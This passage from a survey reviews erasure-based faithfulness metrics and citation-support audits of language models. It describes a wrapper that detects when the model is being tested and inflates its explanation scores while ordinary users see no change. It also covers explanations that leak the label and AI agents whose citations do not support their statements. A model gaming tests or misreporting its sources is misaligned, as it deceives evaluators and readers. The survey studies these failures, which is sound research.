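Carton and colleagues found this dependence when they held the evidence fixed and changed the model. They scored human rationales from six datasets, four from ERASER, on four types of model. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models. The scores also kept fluctuating during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled, sometimes by enough to reverse the ranking of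 two close competitors.

They therefore recommend dividing the removal drop by the drop from deleting the entire input, similar to their correction for sufficiency. On FEVER, removing the human rationale had seemed to matter much more when the text refuted a claim than when it supported one. This difference largely disappeared after the correction, so it came from the model's tendency to predict "supports". Similar differences on Movie Reviews and MultiRC remained.

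Newer models have the same problem. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) apply the ERASER formulas to five models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens. They then delete some of each model's attention layers, a common way to reduce the computation a model needs. Deleting one layer from Llama-3 8B left its accuracy on BoolQ at 82%. But with LIME as the explanation method, the removal drop fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and the sufficiency gap rose from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers deleted, the scores were back near their original values, at 0.342 and 0.125. Tropeano and colleagues attribute part of the general decline in scores to lower confidence, since both formulas start from the model's confidence on the full input. Whatever its cause, the swing in Llama-3's scores was larger than the differences between explanation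 methods in the Movie Reviews table.

The safest use of these scores is therefore to compare explanation methods on the same model and data, with a random ranking as a baseline. They are much weaker evidence that one model is more explainable than another.

### Do human rationales pass the tests?

Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often don't score well on erasure benchmarks, even though researchers often treat them as the correct answer. With RoBERTa, the average removal drop for human rationales was between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the dataset.

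Some human rationales scored poorly because the annotators left out evidence. In one case, the claim to check was that *No Way Out* was released in 1997, and the text said that *No Way Out* is an album by Puff Daddy and came out in 1997. The human rationale omitted the album's title and scored 0.005 for sufficiency, on a scale where 1 is best. In another case, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one. That rationale scored 1.0 for sufficiency but 0.001 for necessity, because the model could still classify the comment as an attack from the one left unmarked. In other cases, such as the man who "sits" on a couch, the rationale was fine but the model had not learned the task properly.

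Carton and colleagues also checked whether a loss of confidence means a loss of accuracy, and found that it often doesn't. Human rationales for MultiRC scored 0.85 for sufficiency, which corresponds to an average confidence loss of 0.15, yet RoBERTa became more accurate when given only the rationales. Rationales for a set of short film reviews had almost the same sufficiency score, but accuracy fell when the model was given only those. Retraining the model on rationales alone improved its rationale-only accuracy on four of the six datasets. An ordinary sufficiency test therefore measures both whether the rationale contains enough information and whether a model trained on full texts can perform well on fragments.

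A further experiment tested whether the words in a rationale are redundant or work only together. The researchers moved randomly chosen words from the rationale back into the rest of the text, a few at a time, and recalculated the sufficiency and necessity scores. If the words are redundant, the rationale stays sufficient even after losing many of them, but its necessity falls quickly because a single returned word can restore the prediction. If the words work only together, sufficiency falls quickly and necessity falls slowly, because a returned word has little effect without the others. Human rationales for Movie Reviews, the short film reviews and the Wikipedia comments followed the redundant pattern, while those for MultiRC and e-SNLI mostly followed the second pattern. This makes sense because a film review may praise the film ten times, whereas a MultiRC question requires the reader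 to combine sentences.

### What sufficiency says about learning from rationales

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether a model can learn from a rationale that is sufficient for it, as seems natural to expect. The study used six datasets and four small language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. It measured the sufficiency gap of human rationales and compared it with two kinds of learning. In the first, a model learned to pick out the rationale words, and in the second, it learned the main task while training pushed its attention towards those words.

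Neither kind of learning had a clear link to the gap. For BERT, the correlation between a dataset's gap and the benefit from guided attention was negative, as predicted (−0.49), but with six data points it was far from significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. Guided attention was also inconsistent in its benefit, raising average performance in six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest gain was for BERT in recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data, where the F1 score rose by 14%.

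The results for individual texts went against the prediction. In that argument task, the accuracy of BERT with guided attention was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the largest gaps than on the tenth with the smallest. For another model, ModernBERT, the difference was 1 point in its best task. The way the gaps are calculated may explain part of the pattern. Kamp and colleagues track the model's confidence in the correct label, whereas ERASER tracks confidence in the label the model chose. When a model is wrong, its confidence in the correct label is usually low and has little room to fall, so large gaps tend to occur where the model is right.

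They conclude that the gap reflects the rest of the text more than the rationale, and propose calling it "contextual impact". This follows fairly directly from the gap's definition as the confidence that the context adds to the rationale. A gap near zero could mean that the rationale is strong, that evidence for and against the answer in the context cancels out, or that the model is equally unsure with and without the context.

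In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that guiding a model's attention towards randomly selected words often produced improvements similar to those from human rationales, so improvement from guided attention is not a pure measure of a rationale's value either. Human rationales did have an advantage when the training texts contained a strong misleading clue, in this case punctuation that matched the label.

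### How researchers use the scores on current language models

The models in ERASER's original results are outdated, but researchers still use its two scores. They have had to adapt them because a current language model may write free text instead of choosing from a few labels, and its confidence may not be available. The adapted scores keep their original names but are calculated differently, sometimes with the scale reversed.

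*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the prediction changes, without considering confidence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) covers generated text. The model writes again from altered input, and a second model judges whether the original sentence follows from the new text. In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) test the values that an AI system cites from a child's record.

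| Work | "Sufficiency" | "Comprehensiveness" |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues; Tropeano and colleagues | Confidence lost when only the evidence remains; low is good | Confidence lost when the evidence is removed; high is good |
| Carton and colleagues | 1 minus that loss; high is good | The same loss, with negative values set to zero; high is good |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | Share of predictions that stay the same; high is good | Share of predictions that change; high is good |
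| *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* | How well the original sentence survives with the evidence alone; high is good | How well it survives without the evidence; low is good |
| Palacios and colleagues | 1 minus the change in predicted probability; high is good | Share of citations that each shift the probability by at least 0.10 when masked alone |

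These papers define "sufficiency" differently, so a score of 0.95 is very good in some and very bad in others. Even with consistent definitions, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanation methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses softened versions of both scores on Llama-3.1-70B. The method it introduces had the best average for comprehensiveness but not for sufficiency, where methods that concentrate on a few words sometimes did better.

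Palacios and colleagues tested their system, Cedar, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and predicts outcomes such as high blood pressure in young people with diabetes. When they masked everything Cedar had not cited, the predicted probability moved by only 0.05 on average, giving a sufficiency of 0.95. But Cedar cited about 29 values per patient with type 2 diabetes, so much of the record was still visible. Some of the outcomes are also rare, and Cedar might give them a low probability on almost any record. Repeating the test with 29 random values would show how much the choice of citations contributed to the score.

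Masking a single citation shifted the probability by 0.10 or more for only 8% of citations for type 2 diabetes and 5% for type 1. But masking the ten most important citations together shifted it by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten random values. The citations were important collectively but mostly redundant individually, like the blood test and the heart trace. ERASER's original formula removes the whole rationale at once, so it would have shown the larger effect directly.

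The citations and reasoning were usually enough for human readers too. Two specialists saw only this material for 63 cases of type 2 diabetes, and they reached the same prediction as Cedar in 92% and 89% of them. Cedar was wrong in 31 of the cases, and in 29 of those at least one specialist made the same mistake. The specialists could not see the rest of the record, so they had no way to notice contrary evidence that Cedar had not cited.

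## Can we trust scores obtained by deleting text?

The tests described so far all give a model damaged input, such as a film review without its adjectives or a medical record cut down to one line. Such inputs are rare in training data. If confidence falls after a deletion, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may just be responding erratically to broken text. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem because the altered input lies outside the range of the training data.

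In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. A standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new model trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the original model's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

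### Confident answers from meaningless fragments

Confidence can also stay high when it should fall. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input while the model's prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. When they had reduced the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. On a sufficiency test, "did" would score as excellent evidence, with a gap of −0.13.

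The model always saw the full paragraph, so it could presumably guess what someone was likely to ask about it. People found this much harder, and their score on the reading task fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they saw only the shortened questions. They preferred the model's shortened questions to questions cut at random to the same length only 54% of the time.

In another example, the paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos did. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues argue that the test correctly shows that the model did not need the word, and that the fault is in the model. They attribute this to overconfidence, since nothing in training had taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. Extra training to make the models uncertain on such fragments helped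 somewhat, increasing the average shortened question from 2.3 to 5.0 words with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

### What else influences the scores

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual objection needs a stronger argument. They say that when a single trained model's confidence falls after words are removed, there is no doubt that the removal caused the fall. A model trained on text with missing words might respond differently, but they consider that a different model.

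Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, but on unfamiliar input the model's output also depends on things unrelated to evidence, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights.

They illustrate this with a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. A tester then replaces each word with a mask, a special token that stands for missing text. The model never saw a mask by itself in training, so its output for one depends largely on its random starting weights. Suppose it gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask 0.90, removing "wonderful" lowers the probability by 0.05. If different starting weights lead it to give the mask 0.30, the drop is 0.65, even though the model may have learned the same thing about "wonderful" in both cases.

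### Higher scores from the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can exploit this weakness. They built a wrapper around a model that classifies film reviews. It works as follows:

1. A second network, the case detector, judges whether the input is a full review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with the highlighted words missing. For altered reviews, it also judges which label the original model had predicted.
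2. For a full review, the wrapper passes on the original model's output unchanged.
3. For the highlighted words alone, it reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted label.
4. For the remaining words, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

Ordinary users submit full reviews, so they get essentially the same predictions and explanations as before. The F1 score for classifying reviews is 92.4 with or without the wrapper. Only testers who delete words see a difference. If the original model's confidence is 0.7 on a full review and 0.4 on the remainder, the removal drop is 0.3. With a perfect detector, the drop becomes 0.7.

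The results below are for ERASER's Movie Reviews, with the top 10% of tokens highlighted:

| Highlighting method | Removal drop, original | Removal drop, wrapped | Sufficiency gap, original | Sufficiency gap, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The sufficiency gap was already small, so it had less room to improve than the removal drop. The original model was still 77.7% confident on average after the highlighted words were removed, so the removal drop could still improve a lot.

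Random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 that LIME's highlights scored on the unwrapped model. This happens because the wrapper responds to the kind of input it receives, regardless of which words were highlighted. A review with a random tenth of its words missing usually looks different from an intact one, and the detector identified the right case 85% of the time. Because nine-tenths of the review remains, the detector can also recover the original prediction, and the wrapper then assigns that prediction no confidence.

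### Explanations that smuggle in the answer

An explanation method can also score well by hiding the answer in its choice of evidence, as in the one-word code that Yu and colleagues warned about. Researchers call this label leakage. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example using images of handwritten digits. One network selected a single pixel from each image, and a second network identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. The pixel's position can serve as a code for the digit, even though its colour reveals almost nothing about it.

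Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a test in which an independent evaluator predicts the label from the selected features. They train the evaluator on inputs with about half the features hidden at random, so it cannot learn any code the selecting network uses to signal the label. If the network conveyed the label through the position of a selected pixel, the evaluator should do badly.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make the idea precise. An explanation leaks if

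P(label | selected values, the method selected these features) ≠ P(label | selected values).

An explanation method could show a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither fact is evidence of pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule could infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

Leakage can also be less obvious. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury determines which scan is relevant for a patient with chest pain. If the test is abnormal, heart imaging matters, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that highlights only the scan leaves out the test that made it relevant.

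Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in explanations by Llama 3. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A final sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The prompt asked Llama 3 for every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence. A reader who saw only that adjective could not tell whether it described the film or the day.

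EVAL-X doesn't catch every such case. Hsia and colleagues took the model's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the original model, within the ten-point margin they allowed before counting an explanation as leaking. This trick is closer to post-rationalisation than to a secret code, because the words may be real evidence about the film even though they had no part in producing the prediction. Puli and colleagues prove a related limit: a leaking explanation can outscore one that doesn't leak when both must be short. They propose subtracting a penalty for leakage, but estimating it requires training more models, and those may be wrong.

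A simpler warning sign is an explanation that predicts the label better than the full input does. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found such explanations with several methods that had access to the true label.

### Retraining after removal

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar input is to train models on it. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), Hooker and colleagues remove the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from both the training and test images, then train new models from scratch. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels probably carried useful information.

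The ROAR paper tested the approach on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that wrongly put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On real photographs, several popular explanation methods did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.

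To run ROAR, Hooker and colleagues trained five new models for every method at every level of removal, which would be impractical for a large language model. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so a doctor cannot use it to check whether the explanation for one patient is right, and the retrained models differ from the one the doctor uses. If evidence is redundant, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Jethani and colleagues add that retraining can teach the new model a code hidden in the pattern of removed features. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAR is also persistently biased towards blurry explanations.

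### Training on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues instead prepare the model for deletions during training by adding a second copy of each text, with the same correct label but 50–95% of its words hidden at random. Researchers can then run ordinary deletion tests on the model, one explanation at a time. Accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

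The explanation scores often got worse. On BoolQ, a search that tried many random explanations and kept the best found a removal drop of 0.56 for the ordinary model, but only 0.32 for the prepared one. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made high scores too easy to reach, because they make it easier for a search to find a deletion that sends confidence to 0 or 1. This would be a milder form of the wrapper's effect, without any intent to deceive. But the prepared model was also trained to answer from whatever text is left, so it may depend less on particular words. Part of the fall would then reflect a real change in the model.

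This remedy explains a model trained on incomplete text, which may differ from the model already in use. Also, an outside auditor usually can't retrain a commercial model.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

A tester can fill the gaps left by deleted words with plausible ones, without changing the model. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues did this for hate speech classifiers in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022). In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because mentioning women isn't hateful in itself.

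A word's necessity score measures how often the prediction changed when that word was replaced, sometimes along with others. Its sufficiency score measures how often the prediction stayed the same when the word was kept and others were replaced. Each word was scored on about 100 altered sentences, and those with fewer replacements counted for more in the necessity score. The replacements came from a language model trained only on neutral comments. Otherwise, the model might have written new abuse around a word like "Muslims", which the classifier would have been right to flag.

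They tested six classifiers, trained on three datasets with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general. The scores came from openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims. Balkır and colleagues then checked whether these scores matched the classifiers' mistakes on other, intact sentences. Some of the results for sufficiency were:

| Classifier (dataset and label) | Group named | Sufficiency of the group's name | Neutral or positive sentences wrongly flagged |
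|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | Women | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.81 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Women | 0.43 | 31% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Women | 0.64 | 42% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Muslims | 0.88 | 96% |

Classifiers with high sufficiency scores reacted to the mere mention of a group, while a low necessity score meant that the target of a hostile remark had little effect on the output. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and flagged 37% of hostile remarks about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier had necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97 and flagged none of these remarks.

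A single importance score did not reflect some of these differences. SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, gave "Muslims" a score of 0.39 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson one. Yet the Founta classifier wrongly flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged only 22%. Six classifiers and two groups are a small sample, but this is better evidence than a high erasure score would be because it was checked on intact sentences.

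Replacement takes more computing time than deletion, and the new text can introduce new evidence. In one case, replacement turned a sentence calling a group "the dumbest people" into a denial that American people are the dumbest, changing both its meaning and its target. Hase and colleagues found that averaging over likely replacements often reduced accuracy by over ten points more than the best of the five removal methods they compared.

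Whether words are deleted or replaced can change whether an explanation appears better than random. *ICE* tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, measuring how often highlighted words preserved the answer better than the same number of random words. For words highlighted by Llama 3.2's attention on e-SNLI, the figure was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% when words from other texts filled the gaps. For a Qwen model on the same task, it was about 77% with either method. In five of 28 such comparisons, switching methods moved the score across the paper's threshold for positive evidence.

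### Do large language models cope better?

Modern language models may not handle deletions sensibly either, even though they have seen a great deal of untidy text. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 programming problems. About 85% of the solutions still passed after what the paper describes as deleting 90% of the prompt. (Its method section describes removing a tenth of the remaining text ten times, which would leave about 35%.) The pass rate fell to 65% when a neutral placeholder replaced the function's descriptive name. The models had probably recognised well-known problems from the name and supplied familiar solutions, much as the older model answered the question "did".

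In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted every noun and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–70% on MNLI, a widely used dataset, but only 14–29% on ANLI, which people wrote to fool AI models. The much older RoBERTa kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Model size also made little difference, as the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

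The difference between the datasets seems to come from clues such as negation, which often signals a contradiction in MNLI and remains when nouns are deleted. To rule out memorization of the test items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new ones, some in MNLI's style and some without its clues. All eight models handled missing nouns better on the MNLI-style items. This advantage reversed when the researchers deleted the function words that carry the clues.

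Deletion also pushed models towards a default answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of intact MNLI items and 87% of items with their nouns deleted. Based on its raw answers, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing, but correcting for this bias raised the figure to 49%. The same shift can distort a removal drop, making evidence look less necessary when the original answer is the default and more necessary when it isn't.

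### Which uses survive

Comparing explanations on one model against a random baseline is still reasonable, since the baseline exposes much of the inflation in the wrapped model. Attention's removal drop of 0.89 is only 0.24 above the random result, compared with an advantage of 0.17 before wrapping. However, the baseline does not restore the correct ranking, because LIME's advantage fell from 0.37 to 0.17 and attention overtook it. *ICE* recommends using random baselines and at least two ways of removing words, and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Its 50 random comparisons per explanation require about 50 times as much computation.

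The scores work better for identifying possible problems to check on normal inputs, as Balkır and colleagues did when they followed up the scores with intact sentences about women and Muslims. They are much less suitable as a pass mark, especially if a system's developer knows the test in advance. The wrapper earned nearly perfect scores without improving any explanation.

Some deletions also leave an ordinary input. Many patients never have a particular blood test, so a hospital assistant was probably trained on some records without one, and a drop in confidence after removing that entry is fairly easy to interpret. But the assistant may have learned that doctors skip the test when they aren't worried, in which case its absence is evidence too. A record that contains *only* a blood test is much less common, so the sufficiency gap is harder to trust here than the removal drop. Editing the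 result from abnormal to normal, as in Pearl's measures, would keep the record realistic.

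## Do cited sources support the statements they accompany?

A reader can check a citation by opening the source and seeing whether the statement follows from it, without deleting anything or running the model again. This is a question about sufficiency for a reader. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used definition. When a system supplies a statement s along with source text P, the statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

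The main example is a conversation about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks how old he was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence by itself, because it doesn't say who "he" is or when he was 25. Annotators therefore work out the full meaning from the conversation before they compare it with the source. The source, an encyclopedia paragraph, gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. Annotators count the statement as supported because a reader can work out his age from those dates, even though the paragraph doesn't mention it.

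The standard is less clear about how much a reader may infer. In another example, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. A reader has to add the numbers, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. People with different background knowledge may reasonably disagree about whether the source supports the statement. The standard also doesn't test whether the statement is true, since a statement can follow from a source that is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate tests.

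### Scoring several citations at once

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this standard into two automatic scores. In its benchmark, ALCE, models answer questions using 100-word passages and cite up to three of them per statement.

- Citation recall is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together entail it. Otherwise it is 0.
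- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone *and* the other citations still support the statement without it.

Suppose the statement about Harrison's age cites three passages. Passage A gives his date of birth, B gives the album's release date, and C identifies him as the Beatles' lead guitarist. Together they entail the statement, so recall is 1. Neither A nor B is enough alone, but the statement no longer follows if either is removed, so both count as relevant. C does not support the statement alone, and A and B are sufficient without it, so C counts as irrelevant and precision is 2/3.

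The removal step takes a passage out of the evidence and checks whether the statement still follows from the rest. It resembles an erasure test, but it doesn't rerun the model that wrote the answer. The score therefore measures whether a reader needs the passage to support the statement, and a citation can pass even if the model never used the source.

Redundant evidence complicates this score too. Li and Ng (2024), in *Think&Cite*, use a stricter rule, under which a citation counts only if the remaining citations fail to support the statement without it. The two rules give different results when C is a biography that states Harrison's age directly:

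| Citations for Harrison's age | Precision of each, ALCE rule | Precision of each, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date, release date, page about his guitar playing | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Birth date, release date, biography stating his age | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two biographies, each stating his age | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under the stricter rule, a statement with two independent sources scores worse than one with a single source. Li and Ng use the score to guide their system as it writes, so the system could learn to leave out a second source that a reader would want. Gao and colleagues chose to avoid this penalty because people often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and readers may appreciate several sources for medical advice, for example. But their rule exempts only sources that each support the statement on their own. In the second row, both dates still count as irrelevant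 even though together they confirm the biography.

### Automatic checkers and partial support

Reading every source takes too long for a large benchmark, so researchers use entailment checkers, which are models that judge whether a statement follows from a passage. The checker in ALCE agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision, and it ranked the systems in the same order as people did. It gives only yes-or-no verdicts and cannot recognise partial support, which biases its precision scores slightly downward. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriCite* that checkers also struggle when a single statement needs several citations.

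The scores become less reliable when a system is selected for doing well on them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised recall as measured by the checker from 75.3 to 83.9. Recall as judged by people rose about half as much, from 74.7 to 79.3.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, examined 4,649 citations that three AI models made to real publications. The cited paper fully supported the statement in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The share of acceptable citations is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts. The share of wrong papers also depended on the judge and was 10.6% with a second AI model.

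*CompareDR* (2026), which compares long AI-written research reports, gives its AI judge explicit rules for such cases. A source that supports only one component of a claim gives partial support. Several sources may support a claim jointly, but the judge must not fill in missing premises. A source that the judge cannot obtain does not count as contradicting the claim. The *Lord of the Rings* example would probably fail under these rules, because the source never states that the three films form the trilogy.

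### How long should a cited passage be?

A short citation seems easier to check than a whole web page, and many benchmarks ask models to cite single sentences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested whether citing such short passages is a good idea. They gave four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions, each with the full document needed to answer it. They divided the documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences for the models to cite. Larger blocks contain more text, so they compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text.

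Citation F1, which combines precision and recall, was never highest with the smallest available block size. The best size was usually four to eight sentences. When Llama-70B cited 8–15 sentences in total, its F1 was 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with blocks of eight. Overall answer correctness hardly changed, by −2.3% to +4.4% across the four models. In one example, the model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named a person, and missed the neighbouring sentences that stated the relevant family relationship. A paragraph-sized block included all these sentences.

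Part of this gain comes from how the study calculates precision. A block counts as correct if anything in it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight neighbouring sentences, three of them relevant. Precision is 3/8 if they are separate citations but 1 if they form one block, although the reader sees the same text. Wang and colleagues respond that recall, which they judge on all the cited text together, does not have this problem and fell at the largest block size in 14 of 16 comparisons. That is good evidence that very large blocks cause harm, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement between sentences and paragraphs is real.

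The study did not measure how easily people could check the citations, but its results still weaken the case for citing single sentences, because models rarely cited one well-chosen sentence. Statements in the group citing 8–15 single sentences cited about nine on average, and only 30–39% of the cited sentences were relevant. Block size can also change how the models rank. When models cited 16–31 sentences, Llama-8B scored higher than both Llama-70B and the 120-billion-parameter model if the sentences were cited in blocks of two, but lower than both if they were cited in blocks of four.

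### What audits have found

Many audits of medical citations check only whether the source exists. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked references on orthopaedic guidelines against the PubMed database and found that 49.34% were fully correct. The study describes this as an upper bound on reliability, because a correct reference may still fail to support the claim. An earlier evaluation, SourceCheckup, tested whether sources supported the medical statements they accompanied. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, SourceCheckup found that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve their sources.

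Systems that search the web and write long reports have the same weakness. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. An AI judge decided whether each listed source supported each statement, and its verdicts correlated moderately (0.62) with human ones on 100 checks. Some of the results from August 2025 were:

| Measure | GPT-5, deep research | GPT-5, web search | YouChat, deep research |
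|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that support their statement | 79.1% | 31.4% | 72.3% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 58.9% | 74.6% |
| Listed sources needed to cover all supported statements | 87.5% | 32.8% | 63.2% |

YouChat's results show why accurate citations are not enough. Most of its citations were accurate, but about three-quarters of the statements relevant to the question had no support in any listed source. A reader who checked a few citations could easily miss this. The last row gives another test of necessity, this time of which sources are needed for support. In GPT-5's web search answers, about a third of the listed sources would have been enough to support every statement that had support.

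Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific facts in only 39–77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 11 and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

More searching made support worse. The table shows the share of checks in which the page supported the facts, as the limit on searches and other tool calls increased:

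| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but their method may account for some of it. They check each statement against one source at a time, so a statement of Harrison's age would fail against both sources if one gave his birth date and the other the release date. They also apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have none, including any it was not meant to cover. Both rules would lower the scores of reports that combine many sources, and agents that search more may write more such reports. Venkit and colleagues also judge sources one at a time, so their figures for unsupported statements may be somewhat too high.

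Other audits have produced better results. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports these figures but warns that such scores overestimate reliability if 3–13% of the links are invented. The audits used different questions, models and judging rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

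A report may also lose good citations during revision. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) examined how research agents revise their own reports. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations per report.

### Better answers with worse citations

A model can give correct answers with citations that don't support them. In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT answered explanatory questions from memory, and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. These answers contained more of the expected claims than when the model read five passages first (18.6% versus 12.0%), but their citation recall was much lower (15.5 versus 51.1). Many of the statements were correct but did not closely match any retrieved passage.

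Training can produce a similar split. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained small models to answer questions about tables and to cite specific cells for every reasoning step. The models first learned the format from about 1,000 worked examples. They then practised on new questions and received a reward for

answer F1 + 0.3 × (share of cited cells that exist) + 0.5 × (support from the cited cells) + 0.2 × (brevity of citations),

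with a penalty for broken formatting. Answer F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. *RSAT* calls the support term "faithfulness", but it comes from an entailment checker that compares each step with its cited cells. It therefore measures support, and does not test whether the model used those cells.

| Training | Qwen 7B, answer F1 | Qwen 7B, support | Llama 8B, answer F1 | Llama 8B, support |
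|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 0.576 | 0.234 | 0.555 | 0.288 |
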